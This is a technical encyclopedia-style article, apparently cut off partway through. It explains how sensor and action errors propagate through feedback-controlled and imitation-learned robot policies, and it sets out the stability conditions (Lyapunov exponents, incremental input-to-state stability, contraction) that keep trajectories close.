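# Input and process stability in sequential decision processes

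## What happens when a policy acts on a slightly wrong state?

Input and process stability is a property of systems that a controller steers one decision at a time, such as robot arms, drones and simulated walking machines. The controller chooses each action from a reading of the system's current state, and these readings are usually slightly wrong. For example, a camera may place a cup a few millimetres too far left, or a joint sensor may drift. Roughly, when a system and its controller have the property, acting on slightly wrong readings leaves the system close to where exact readings would have taken it. Without the property, the same errors may grow until the robot misses the cup. Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2023) defined it in *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* while working out when a robot can learn reliably from recorded demonstrations. Under their definition,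 when the policy acts on slightly wrong readings, each step may depend only mildly on the error, and the resulting trajectory must still tolerate small changes in the actions. Many of the underlying ideas come from control theory, the engineering study of feedback.

### States, actions and policies

Time runs in steps. At step t the system has a state x(t), which contains everything that determines what happens next. For a robot arm this means the joint angles and velocities, plus the positions of the objects within reach. The controller applies an action u(t), and the dynamics, a function f, produce the next state:

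x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

A policy π is the rule that picks the action. For each state, it may return one action or a probability distribution over actions, from which the controller samples. The sequence of states and actions in one run is a trajectory, and the number of decisions in it is the horizon H. If a controller picks a robot arm's action 20 times a second for 20 seconds, the horizon is 400.

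The policy receives an observed state x(t) + e(t), where e(t) is the sensor error, so it takes the action π(x(t) + e(t)). The dynamics still start from the true state x(t). This is an idealisation, because real robots mostly read camera images rather than lists of coordinates. Block and colleagues argue that it loses no generality as long as the images or touch readings are enough to recover the state. When they are not, a theory must also handle uncertainty about the state, which their analysis does not cover.

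A closed-loop controller bases each action on the latest observed state, while an open-loop controller fixes its actions in advance. An open-loop controller takes no readings during the run, so sensor errors during the run cannot affect it, but it also cannot correct any deviations. According to *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020), feedback can damp disturbances and stabilise systems, but it may also cause instability, and it feeds measurement noise into the system. Many current robot policies fall between open and closed loop. They choose a chunk of several actions and execute the whole chunk before observing the state again.

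### Where errors enter

An error can enter a run in four places. The initial state may differ from the intended one. The observed state may be wrong at any step. The motors may carry out a different action from the one the policy chose. The dynamics may also differ from what was expected, because an object is heavier than usual or a surface more slippery. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a test suite for reinforcement learning (learning a policy by trial and error) with a separate module for each of the last three kinds of error. In its formal model, the policy picks its action from the corrupted state, and the environment then computes the next state from the true one.

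A sensor error e affects the system only through the policy, which turns it into an input perturbation of π(x + e) − π(x). That perturbation shifts the next state. Even if every later reading is perfect, the policy then chooses an action for a state the system would not otherwise have been in, and the dynamics carry the difference forward again, so one bad reading can affect every state after it.

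In practice, the effect of an error depends on where it enters the system. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven vision-language-action models, robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction, on 40 simulated manipulation tasks. With clean inputs, the models succeeded in 79% to 97% of runs. Noise in the reported position and orientation of the robot's hand reduced success to an average of 39% of the clean rate. Dropped commands reduced it to 70%, as did changes in how objects moved. Delayed commands did more harm than dropped ones, reducing it to 48%. These figures support a rough ranking at best, because a noisy pose reading and a dropped command can't be measured in a common unit, and the order depends partly on how strong the testers made each disturbance.

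### A worked example

A system with a single number as its state is enough to show the main effects:

x(t+1) = 1.1 x(t) + u(t)

With no action, the state moves 10% further from zero at every step. The policy tries to hold it at zero by pushing back in proportion to the reading, u(t) = −k (x(t) + e(t)). The number k is the gain, and it sets how hard the policy pushes. Let the sensor error never exceed 0.01 in size. Substituting the action into the dynamics gives

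x(t+1) = (1.1 − k) x(t) − k e(t)

Exact readings from the same starting point would have produced another trajectory, x\*(t), with x\*(t+1) = (1.1 − k) x\*(t). Subtracting one equation from the other gives a recursion for the deviation d(t) = x(t) − x\*(t), which starts at zero:

d(t+1) = (1.1 − k) d(t) − k e(t)

The first term carries the old deviation forward. The second adds a new input perturbation. Written out in full, the recursion becomes

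d(t) = −k [ e(t−1) + (1.1 − k) e(t−2) + (1.1 − k)² e(t−3) + … + (1.1 − k)^(t−1) e(0) ]

Every past sensor error is still in the sum, multiplied by a power of 1.1 − k. Everything now depends on that factor. (For nonlinear systems, the Lyapunov exponent measures the corresponding average rate of growth or decay.)

With k = 0.6 the factor is 0.5, so each step halves the old deviation and adds at most 0.006 of new error. The total deviation therefore never exceeds 0.006 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 0.012, no matter how many steps the process runs.

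With k = 0.05, the policy pushes in the right direction but too weakly, and the factor is 1.05. A constant error of 0.01 causes a deviation of 0.01 × (1.05^t − 1), which reaches about 1.3 after 100 steps, roughly 130 times the sensor error. Even if only the first reading is wrong, the deviation after 100 steps is still 0.06.

With k = 2 the factor is −0.9. The system is stable because deviations shrink by a tenth at each step, but the policy overcorrects, so the deviation flips sign every time. The policy also doubles each sensor error. If the errors alternate in sign at each step, their contributions add up, and the size of the deviation approaches 0.02 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.2. A constant error causes a much smaller deviation because successive contributions nearly cancel.

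Size of the deviation after 100 steps:

| Gain k | Factor 1.1 − k | Constant error of 0.01 | Error alternating between +0.01 and −0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.3 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 2 | −0.9 | 0.011 | 0.2 |

The system is stable for any gain k between 0.1 and 2.1, and its worst-case deviation is then 0.01 × k / (1 − |1.1 − k|). This deviation is smallest at k = 1.1, where it is 0.011, so no gain brings it below the sensor error. Raising the gain above 1.1 makes the deviation larger. MIT's lecture notes *Noise Performance of Feedback Controllers* (2024) illustrate the same trade-off on a propeller-driven arm. Higher gains speed up convergence, but the same sensor noise then produces more noise in the output.

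Open-loop control of this system would remove the sensor errors but leave the factor at 1.1, so an error of 0.01 in the initial state would grow to about 1.2 in 50 steps. If the factor were 0.9 instead, the same error would shrink to almost nothing, and playing back a fixed plan would be quite safe. Whether feedback is worth the sensor errors it introduces depends on whether the system would amplify or shrink errors without it.

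The table also shows that the effect of a sensor error depends on its pattern over time as well as its size. At k = 0.6 a constant error is the worst kind. The policy settles at −0.012 instead of zero and stays there, because its readings indicate that no correction is needed. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (Malili, 2026) reports a similar result in simulated robot arms. Policies trained with noise on the reported position of the object learned to discount that reading. On recorded states, a false position changed their actions by only a fraction of what it did to a policy trained on clean data. Most of that protection disappeared once the policies ran in closed loop with a constant offset of 10 mm. In all fifteen policies that passed the checks Malili had set in advance, the offset moved the point where the gripper closed by more than the discount implied. Eight of them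 met the criterion for following the false position fully.

Until the gripper touches something, a constant 10 mm offset gives the policy exactly the inputs it would receive if the object had been moved 10 mm. With fast, independent noise, by contrast, successive errors partly average out.

### Policies that copy an expert

Much of the later theory concerns policies that are learned rather than designed by hand. Imitation learning means learning a policy from an expert's recorded trajectories. Behaviour cloning, its most direct form, fits a function that predicts the expert's action from the state. For a policy that sees the full state, Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, writes this as a regression that minimises the sum of |u_i − π(x_i)|² over the recorded pairs of states x_i and actions u_i. The method is crude, but it works well enough that Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral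 Cloning Mystery*, call it a foundation of large-scale robot control.

A cloned policy makes mistakes even when its sensors are perfect, because the fit is never exact. Each mistake is a small difference between the expert's action and the policy's, and it enters the dynamics in the same place as the term −k e(t) in the example. The recordings cover only states that the expert visited, so as the deviation grows, the policy moves into states with no demonstrations. Its mistakes there tend to be larger, and they push it further out. This growth of small one-step mistakes into large trajectory errors is called compounding error.

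*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) traces the problem to standard learning theory's assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution. A learned policy breaks this assumption because it influences its own future inputs. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the resulting bound. A policy that errs with probability ε on the expert's states can make an average of up to H²ε mistakes in a run of H steps, because it has H chances to make a first mistake and each one can lead to mistakes on all the remaining steps. With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, the policy would average 0.1 mistakes per run on the expert's states but could average up to 10 in its own runs.

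Counting mistakes works for discrete choices, such as which button to press. A motor command is a real number that a learned policy almost never reproduces exactly, so the theory for robots measures distances instead. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) distinguishes on-expert error from trajectory error. On-expert error, which training reduces, is how far the policy's actions are from the expert's on the expert's own states. Trajectory error is how far the policy's runs end up from the expert's. Compounding is bad when trajectory error is much larger than on-expert error.

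The evidence does not always support blaming a robot's failure on compounding errors. On two simulated tasks, Park and Levine found that policies that took a new reading before every action failed almost completely, while policies that committed to 25 actions at a time did well. This happened even with a continuous supply of fresh training data. Compounding could explain the result, since more frequent decisions bring more frequent mistakes. But Park and Levine also cite a result that counts against this explanation, in which a policy that decided at every step using an old reading performed as well as one that executed actions in chunks.

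### What a stability condition must promise

In the scalar example, for stable gains, the worst-case deviation is the product of the sensor error, 0.01; the gain k, which converts that error into an input perturbation; and 1 / (1 − |1.1 − k|), which adds up what remains of earlier perturbations. This last factor is 2 when k = 0.6 and 10 when k = 2. Robot arms have no such formula, so a stability condition has to supply the bounds.

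The stability condition must ensure that the effects of past differences, whether in the initial state or in earlier actions, fade fast enough that their sum stays finite however long the horizon. It must also ensure that deviations shrink to zero as the perturbations do. The gain k = 2 meets both requirements but still turns an error of 0.01 into a deviation of 0.2. When errors enter through the sensors, the condition must therefore also limit how strongly the policy reacts to a change in the observed state.

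All of this has to hold for the closed loop that will actually run. The dynamics in the example are unstable on their own, stable with a gain of k = 0.6, and unstable with k = 0.05. If the expert uses k = 0.6 and the learned policy ends up near k = 0.05, the expert's stability does not keep the learned policy's loop stable.

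## How does a small error grow into a different trajectory?

In the scalar example, each step multiplied every past error by the same factor, 1.1 − k. A robot's state has many coordinates, and the effect of an error depends on its direction and on where the robot is at the time. The calculation still works with matrices in place of the factor if deviations are small and the dynamics and policy are smooth.

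### Local expansion

Let x\*(t) again be the trajectory with exact readings and d(t) the deviation from it. Three matrices of partial derivatives, taken along x\*(t), describe the effect of small changes at step t. A(t) is the effect of the state on the next state when the action stays the same, and B(t) is the effect of the action on the next state. K(t) is the effect of the observed state on the policy's action. To first order,

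d(t+1) ≈ (A(t) + B(t)K(t)) d(t) + B(t)K(t) e(t)

In the scalar example A = 1.1, B = 1 and K = −k, which gives back the earlier recursion. The matrix J(t) = A(t) + B(t)K(t) is the closed-loop Jacobian, and it depends on the policy as well as the machine. Ramesh and Ravindran (2022), in *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use its continuous-time counterpart to track how fast trajectories separate in simulated arms and pendulums. Written out in full, the recursion becomes

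d(t) ≈ J(t−1)⋯J(0) d(0) + Σ J(t−1)⋯J(s+1) B(s)K(s) e(s), summed over s = 0, …, t−1

The feedback gain K turns each sensor error into an input perturbation, and the input matrix B maps that perturbation into the state. The Jacobian at each later step then stretches, shrinks or rotates the resulting state error.

If J is the same at every step, deviations eventually die out when all its eigenvalues are below one in size, and typically grow exponentially when the largest is above one, as Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) explain in *Gradients are Not All You Need*. But *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics* (2026) points out that eigenvalues do not limit temporary growth when the eigenvectors are not at right angles, which is typical of neural networks. For example, if J has the rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5), both eigenvalues are 0.5, but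 a deviation of 0.01 in the second coordinate becomes 0.1 in the first coordinate after one step and does not fall below 0.01 again until the eighth step. If J alternates between this matrix and its transpose, the eigenvalues are still 0.5 at every step, but the deviation grows about a hundredfold every two steps.

A reliable growth rate therefore has to come from the whole product. The maximal Lyapunov exponent is

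λ = lim (1/t) ln ‖J(t−1)⋯J(0)‖ as t → ∞

*Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) defines the Lyapunov exponent using pairs of trajectories, taking the limit as their initial separation goes to zero before the limit as time goes to infinity. For smooth systems, the two definitions agree.

In the scalar example, λ is ln |1.1 − k|, which is −0.69 for k = 0.6 and +0.049 for k = 0.05. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) describes 1/λ, the Lyapunov time, as the horizon beyond which predictions of the state become effectively meaningless. For k = 0.05, that is about 20 steps. The horizon also depends weakly on the sensor's accuracy. With a sensor ten times as accurate, the deviation takes ln(10)/λ, or about 47, more steps to reach any given size.

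### Sudden switches

Linearisation assumes that similar observed states lead to similar actions, and that similar actions lead to similar next states. Either assumption can fail. Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, gives the example of a dog trying to reach a cat behind an obstacle. If the dog picks its direction from its current position alone, there must be places where a small change in position switches its choice from left to right.

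A continuous policy does not avoid the problem. Suppose a car passes an obstacle on the left when it starts left of centre and on the right when it starts right of centre. If the policy and the dynamics are both continuous, the car's position when it reaches the obstacle varies continuously with its starting position, so some start in between must lead to a collision. Zou, Lyu and colleagues prove a general version of this result in *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024). A continuous policy can avoid collisions by passing on the same side from every start, though some routes will be longer. It cannot avoid them all when the possible starts surround the obstacle.

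In simulations, cars approached an obstacle from starting points 1 cm left of centre, at the centre and 1 cm right of it. A policy designed to switch abruptly between steering left and steering right avoided the obstacle, and the small differences in starting position changed which way it went. Continuous policies blended the two manoeuvres near the centre and drove nearly straight. On a real mobile robot, a continuous policy avoided the obstacle when it started from the sides but hit it when it started from the centre. The dangerous starting positions in simulation spanned less than a centimetre, so tests from random positions would rarely include them.

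For a policy that switches, sensor errors matter most near the switching point. If the policy uses a new reading at every step, each reading can reverse the last decision. Errors that keep placing the system on the wrong side then hold it at the switching point, because every wrong move brings it back, an effect engineers call chattering. Sontag describes a remedy in which the system keeps going in the chosen direction, right or wrong, until it is far enough away that the next reading cannot place it on the wrong side. This requires a known limit on the sensor error. A policy that executes chunks of actions similarly keeps to each decision for several steps.

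Demonstrations often include both routes around an obstacle. Block and colleagues argue that such branching is incompatible with the notions of stability used in earlier imitation theory, which come from control theory. But both routes may reach the goal, so a large deviation is not always a failure.

Contact causes switches in the dynamics. A difference of a fraction of a millimetre in position may determine whether a peg slides into a hole or catches on the rim. *Truly Deterministic Policy Optimization* (2022) cites grazing contacts, where one object barely touches another, as a source of discontinuous dynamics. Metz and colleagues note that a simulation can often regain stability by staying in regions without contact, but that these are often not the interesting ones. Such regions are of little use to a robot that has to pick things up.

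### Unfamiliar states

Compounding error fits into the same recursion. Let m(x) be the difference between the learned policy's action and the expert's in state x, and let all readings be exact. Then

d(t+1) ≈ J(t) d(t) + B(t) m(x(t))

where J(t) is now the expert's closed-loop Jacobian. Behaviour cloning does little to limit m away from the expert's states, as Goyal (2026) notes in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*.

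Suppose the mistake is at most ε on the expert's trajectory, and may increase by up to c for each unit of deviation. In the scalar example,

|d(t+1)| ≤ (|1.1 − k| + c) |d(t)| + ε

With the expert's gain at k = 0.6 and c = 0.3, the factor is 0.8 and the deviation stays below 5ε. With c = 0.55, the factor is 1.05 and the deviation can grow without bound. This growth is a worst case, since some mistakes push the system back towards the expert's trajectory. But a learned policy with a gain of 0.05 reaches the worst case exactly, because its mistake is 0.55x. If the expert holds the system at exactly zero throughout the demonstrations, both policies choose zero action in every recorded state, so the learned policy has no on-expert error even though its closed loop is unstable.

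Mathematically, this is local expansion with the learned policy's K in place of the expert's. In practice, it differs because no test on the expert's states can detect it.

### Unbounded growth and chaos

With a gain of 0.05, the deviation in the scalar example grows forever. Real machines have joint stops and limited motor torque, so their trajectories usually stay within a bounded region. Nearby trajectories can still separate exponentially inside that region, and this combination distinguishes chaos from unbounded instability. *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs* (2021) explains that these trajectories must also fold back, because their separation cannot go to infinity.

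The logistic map is a standard example:

s(t+1) = r s(t) (1 − s(t))

For r = 4, the state stays between 0 and 1 and the exponent is ln 2, so a small error doubles at each step on average. An error of one millionth takes about 20 steps to become comparable to the whole range. After that, the two trajectories are about 0.4 apart on average, which is also the average distance between two states picked independently from a long run.

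If no two states are more than D apart, an initial separation δ can grow by at most a factor of D/δ, so the average growth rate over t steps cannot exceed ln(D/δ)/t. With D = 1 and δ = 0.0001, the limit is 0.009 after 1,000 steps, even if the true exponent is 0.69. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this limit by resetting the perturbations to a small size every 10 steps and averaging the growth between resets.

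The choice of time window also affects results from robot data. Goyal disturbed one action in simulated manipulation tasks, replayed the remaining actions unchanged, and fitted a growth rate to the separation between the original and disturbed trajectories. In demonstrations of a lifting task, 69.7% of states counted as unstable over 8 steps, but only 21.1% did over 24. None counted as stable over either window. The separation typically rose fast and then flattened without reversing, which Goyal attributes to limits set by the geometry of the task. This flattening is not evidence of chaos, because a single wrong command that left the arm permanently 1 cm to the side would produce much the same curve.

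Young and Pugeault distinguish chaos from instability using the full set of Lyapunov exponents, one for each dimension of the state. A small volume of states expands if the sum of the exponents is positive and contracts if it is negative. They call a system chaotic if the largest exponent is positive and the sum is negative, and unstable if both are positive. This rule of thumb can misclassify a system. A pendulum with friction, balanced exactly upright, has a positive largest exponent and a negative sum, so the rule classifies it as chaotic, but after a push it falls and comes to rest hanging down. Wang and colleagues also warn that systems with unstable equilibria can have positive exponents without being chaotic.

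### Why smoothness is not stability

A function is Lipschitz with constant L if changing its input by some amount changes its output by at most L times as much. Let the dynamics have constants L_x for the state and L_u for the action, and let the policy have constant L_π. One closed-loop step can then enlarge a deviation by a factor of at most

L_x + L_u L_π

and t steps by at most that factor to the power t. In the scalar example with k = 0.6, the bound is 1.1 + 1 × 0.6 = 1.7 per step, while the true factor is 0.5. Over ten steps the bound allows 200-fold growth, although the deviation actually shrinks to a thousandth of its size. Lipschitz constants record only the size of an effect, so the bound adds the policy's correction when it should subtract it. At k = 1.1 the bound rises to 2.2, yet the policy removes the whole deviation in one step.

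The same sum appears in reinforcement learning theory. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards (or costs), with those at step t weighted by γ^t, where the discount γ is below one. The value function gives the expected return from each state. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves that the value function is Lipschitz if the rewards are Lipschitz and γ(L_x + L_u L_π) < 1. For k = 0.6, this would require a discount below 0.59, well below the usual 0.99. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. *DeepMDP* (2019) likewise notes that a system may not diverge even when it violates the limit in a similar assumption.

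Some limit is necessary, though. *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* (2022) gives an example in which the dynamics and policy are Lipschitz but the value function is not. It also proves that, in Lipschitz systems, an imitator can underperform its expert by more than any fixed multiple of the average difference between their actions.

### When the return stops being smooth

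The Lyapunov exponent gives a sharper condition because it measures the growth of the closed loop itself. If two runs start δ apart, their costs at step t differ by at most a constant times δe^(λt). Discounting multiplies this by γ^t, so the difference between the returns is at most a constant times

δ Σ e^((λ + ln γ)t)

The sum is finite over an infinite horizon only if λ < −ln γ. Wang and colleagues show that the return is Lipschitz in the starting state when λ is below this threshold, which is about 0.105 for a discount factor of 0.9 and about 0.01 for 0.99.

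Above the threshold, the guarantee is weaker. An initial difference δ grows to the size D of the bounded region after roughly ln(D/δ)/λ steps. By then, because of discounting, the total weight of all later costs is proportional to δ^α, where α = −ln(γ)/λ is less than one. With λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, α is about 0.1, so making the initial difference 1,000 times smaller only halves the bound. A return that varied this sharply around every state would have no slope anywhere and stay jagged at any magnification, like a fractal.

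The theorem gives an upper bound, so it shows only that the return may be fractal. If the cost is constant, for example, the return is flat no matter how chaotic the dynamics are. Young and Pugeault overstate the result when they write that the objective "is a fractal" above the threshold. But Wang and colleagues give an example with a starting state where no better bound is possible.

The proof assumes deterministic dynamics, an infinite horizon and a bounded state space that the system never leaves. The dynamics, the cost and the policy must all be locally Lipschitz, which rules out abrupt left-or-right choices and discontinuous contacts. The separation between trajectories must also stay below a fixed multiple of δe^(λt) at every step, which is a stronger condition than the definition of the exponent requires.

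When the dynamics are differentiable and the policy and cost are smooth, the return over a finite horizon is also smooth, but it can be extremely steep. Rudd-Jones and colleagues show that its Lipschitz constant is at most the reward's Lipschitz constant times the sum of (γK_f)^t over the horizon, where K_f is the largest factor by which the closed loop can multiply an error in one step. For γ = 0.99 and K_f = 1.05, the sum is about 1,200 for 100 steps and 140 million for 400 steps, which makes the 400-step bound too large to be useful with a sensor of finite accuracy.

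Wang and colleagues prove a second version of the theorem for changes to the policy's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Unlike a single wrong sensor reading, which disturbs one action, a change in the parameters can alter the action at every step.

Their experiments vary the parameters. For an inverted pendulum, the return changed smoothly. For the acrobot, a chaotic two-link pendulum, they estimated α at 0.43 with a discount of 0.9, and the curve became rougher as the discount rose to 0.99. But they computed each return from 1,000 steps, and by their own analysis a finite sum is smooth when the dynamics are differentiable. The acrobot plots therefore show enough roughness at the sampled scale to obstruct training, but do not establish a true fractal. The experiments also do not measure how a sensor error affects a finished policy, which Young and Pugeault set out to test.

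### Noise and feedback in chaotic systems

Randomness can smooth the return. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024), a follow-up to the fractal result, shows that adding Gaussian noise to a policy's actions blurs the fine structure of the objective. Rudd-Jones and colleagues look for smoothness in the distribution of returns instead of individual runs. They compare distributions using the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. Let K_P be the largest ratio of the distance between two next-state distributions to the distance between the states that lead to them. If γK_P < 1 and the rewards are Lipschitz, the return distribution is Lipschitz too.

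They argue that noise can keep K_P small even when individual trajectories diverge. They acknowledge that this advantage disappears when the dynamics are deterministic and the policy sees the full state, because K_P then equals K_f. Adding noise from the same distribution to every next state doesn't help either, because two copies of a distribution centred on different points are exactly as far apart in Wasserstein distance as their centres. The theorem therefore covers fewer noisy systems than their discussion suggests.

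In their experiments, the benefit of learning the return distribution depended on whether the policy could suppress the chaos. In two simulated fluid flows it could not, and a method that learned the distribution did better than its standard counterpart. PPO, which trains a randomised policy directly, converged in about a fifth of the time, and no other method achieved a higher return in either flow. In two simpler systems, the policies gradually stabilised the dynamics, and learning the distribution made little consistent difference.

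One of the simpler systems is the logistic map with r = 3.8, where the policy may change r by up to 0.1 to hold the state at the fixed point 0.737. Without control, a small deviation flips sign and grows 1.8-fold at each step. Changing r by an amount a adds about 0.194a to the next state, so setting a to 9.3 times the deviation cancels the growth almost completely. Because a is limited to 0.1 in either direction, this works only within about 0.01 of the fixed point. The policy can wait until the chaotic motion brings the state that close, which it eventually will.

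## Which conditions keep trajectories close together?

A guarantee for a robot has to cover deviations of a known size at every step of a finite run, whereas a Lyapunov exponent describes infinitely small deviations over an infinitely long run. Control theory has several conditions that provide this coverage. Each limits how much of a difference between initial states can remain after t steps, and how far a difference between actions can drive two trajectories apart. The conditions differ in which trajectories they compare and in how fast the differences must fade.

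### Comparison functions

Control theorists write these bounds using two classes of functions. A function σ is of class K if it is continuous, strictly increasing and zero at zero. It is of class K∞ if it also grows to infinity. These functions convert the size of a cause, such as an input perturbation, into a bound on its effect, and the bound shrinks to zero as the cause does. For example, σ(r) = 2r and σ(r) = √r are both of class K∞.

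A function β(s, t) is of class KL if it is of class K in the size s and decreases to zero as the time t grows. One example is 0.5^t s, which halves at every step. Another is s/(1 + t), which takes 9 steps to fall to a tenth of its initial value and 99 steps to fall to a hundredth. A KL bound guarantees that an effect dies out, but does not determine how quickly.

### Stability around a fixed point

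Eduardo Sontag introduced input-to-state stability in 1989. In the discrete-time form that *Remarks on input to state stability of perturbed gradient flows* (2021) gives, a system has the property if there are functions β of class KL and σ of class K∞ such that, for every initial state and every sequence of inputs,

‖x(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0)‖, t) + σ(max ‖u(k)‖), with the maximum over k < t

Here ‖x‖ is the length of the vector x, and zero is the system's resting state when the input is zero. The influence of the initial state fades, and inputs of limited size can push the state only a limited distance from zero. In the scalar example with k = 0.6 and an input perturbation w(t), the closed loop is x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + w(t), so |x(t)| ≤ 0.5^t |x(0)| + 2 max |w(s)|, where the maximum is over times s before t.

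Input-to-state stability suits a thermostat or a hovering drone, which must return to one state. But a robot that copies a demonstration has to follow a moving trajectory, as *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* points out, and its actions along the way are not small. Input-to-state stability guarantees only that each such trajectory stays within some distance of zero. If that distance is 5, two trajectories may be 10 apart, however small the difference that made them diverge.

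A one-dimensional system shows how this can happen:

x(t+1) = g(x(t)) + u(t)

Suppose the next state is g(x) plus the action, where g is zero for states x between −1 and 1, rises with slope 1.5 from 1 to 2, and continues with slope 0.5 above 2, with the mirror image for negative states. Since |g(x)| never exceeds 0.75 |x|, the system is input-to-state stable, but its trajectories can still separate under identical actions. If the action is held at 0.75, the system settles at 0.75 from an initial state of 1.49 and at 2.5 from an initial state of 1.51, so a difference of 0.02 grows to 1.75.

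Pfrommer, Simchowitz and Jadbabaie (2025), in *A Test-Function Approach to Incremental Stability*, give an example in the plane without actions. At each step, the state's distance from the origin is multiplied by a constant factor, such as 0.9. The state also turns about the origin by a fixed angle, anticlockwise if it is on or to the right of a vertical line through the origin and clockwise if it is to the left. Every trajectory converges to the origin. But with an angle of 30 degrees, two states one unit up, one on the line and the other just to its left, are 0.9 apart after one step. They then turn back and forth in opposite directions and are 0.73 apart after the third step.

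In a linear system, the difference between two trajectories obeys the same equation as the state, so stability around zero implies stability between trajectories.

### Stability between trajectories

Incremental input-to-state stability compares two trajectories of the same system, x(t) with inputs u(t) and x′(t) with inputs u′(t):

‖x(t) − x′(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0) − x′(0)‖, t) + σ(max ‖u(k) − u′(k)‖), with the maximum over k < t

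David Angeli defined incremental input-to-state stability for continuous time in 2002. *Incremental stability properties for discrete-time systems*, by Tran, Rüffer and Kellett, develops the discrete-time version. If zero is a rest point, setting x′ and u′ to zero reduces the definition to ordinary input-to-state stability. The two examples above show that ordinary input-to-state stability does not imply the incremental property.

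Pfrommer and colleagues use a weaker version, in which one of the two trajectories is unperturbed. The system with the function g satisfies this version if the unperturbed trajectory takes no action, because that trajectory soon reaches the flat part of g, where differences vanish. It does not satisfy the full version, which also allows both trajectories to have an action of 0.75. The weaker version is often enough for a learned policy, where the system is the closed loop and the unperturbed trajectory is the one that exact readings would produce.

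These conditions don't determine where the trajectories go. Under x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + t, the distance between any two trajectories halves at each step, but all of them diverge to infinity. An imitator that stays close to its expert will therefore perform only about as well as the expert does. A related property, convergent dynamics, requires all trajectories to approach a single bounded one. Tran, Rüffer and Kellett (2016) prove in *Convergence Properties for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* that neither property implies the other.

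### Exponential decay

Much of the theory of imitation learning uses a special case with explicit constants. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, call it exponential incremental input-to-state stability. There must be constants C ≥ 1 and ρ between 0 and 1 such that any two trajectories satisfy

‖x(t) − x′(t)‖ ≤ C ρ^t ‖x(0) − x′(0)‖ + C Σ ρ^(t−1−k) ‖u(k) − u′(k)‖, summed over k = 0, …, t−1

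As in the scalar example, the weight of each past difference shrinks by a fixed factor at each step. If the actions never differ by more than r and the initial states are equal, the deviation stays below C r / (1 − ρ) at any horizon.

The definition can apply to the dynamics f alone or to the closed loop f(x, π(x) + u), where u is now a perturbation added to the policy's action. In the scalar example, the dynamics alone don't satisfy the definition because their factor is 1.1, but the closed loop with a gain of 0.6 satisfies it with C = 1 and ρ = 0.5.

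The constant C allows for temporary growth, such as the tenfold growth under the matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5). A linear system with this matrix meets the definition with ρ = 0.6 only if C is at least about 40. The bound on the deviation caused by a lasting perturbation is then 40 / 0.4 = 100 times the perturbation's size, although the true worst case is about 40 times.

Simchowitz and colleagues describe this as essentially the strongest form of incremental stability. Some robots may come close to it. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* argues that when a policy outputs target positions for the robot's hand and a fast low-level controller tracks them, the system from target to position is incrementally stable even without feedback from the policy. That is plausible for the arm, but not for the objects around it. If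 a cup starts 1 cm further left and nothing touches it, it stays 1 cm further left. Dynamics that include the cup therefore can't satisfy any of the incremental conditions on their own. Only a policy that reacts to the cup's position can make that difference fade.

### Contraction

The deviations in the matrix example grow before they shrink when measured in ordinary units, but not when an error in the second coordinate counts 50 times as much as one in the first. With this weighting, the matrix shrinks every deviation to at most 61% of its size at each step. Converting back to ordinary units introduces a factor of at most 50, so the system meets the exponential definition with C = 50 and ρ = 0.61.

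Contraction extends this idea to nonlinear systems. A contraction metric assigns to each state x a positive definite matrix M(x), which gives a small deviation d the length √(dᵀ M(x) d). The system is contracting if, at every state,

J(x)ᵀ M(f(x)) J(x) ≤ ρ² M(x)

Here f(x) is the next state without perturbation and J(x) is its Jacobian. The matrix inequality means that one step multiplies the length of any small deviation by at most ρ. All eigenvalues of M(x) must also lie between two positive constants, m₁ and m₂. Tran and colleagues note that without the lower limit, an unstable system can pass the test. For example, a system that doubles every deviation appears to contract if the unit of length quadruples at each step. With both limits, the constant C is √(m₂/m₁).

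The inequality covers only small deviations, but it implies that large ones shrink too. If a curve connects two initial states, each step shortens every small piece of it, so the whole curve gets shorter and its ends come together. Tran and colleagues prove that contraction and exponential incremental stability are equivalent for continuously differentiable dynamics without inputs. *On the Sample Complexity of Stability Constrained Imitation Learning* (Tu, Robey and colleagues, 2021) adds perturbed actions, and its result requires that a change in the action move the next state by at most a fixed multiple of that change.

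A jump in the dynamics breaks the argument because it disconnects the curve. Tu and colleagues list piecewise linear systems as examples of contraction, provided that one quadratic function of the state decreases under every piece. The rotating system of Pfrommer and colleagues meets this condition because both of its pieces shrink the distance to the origin by the same factor, but it is not incrementally stable. Tu and colleagues' example therefore holds only if the pieces also agree where they meet.

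### Slower decay

Some systems forget their past too slowly for any choice of C and ρ. Tu and colleagues study a family that includes

x(t+1) = x(t) − 0.5 x(t)³ / (1 + x(t)²) + 0.5 u(t)

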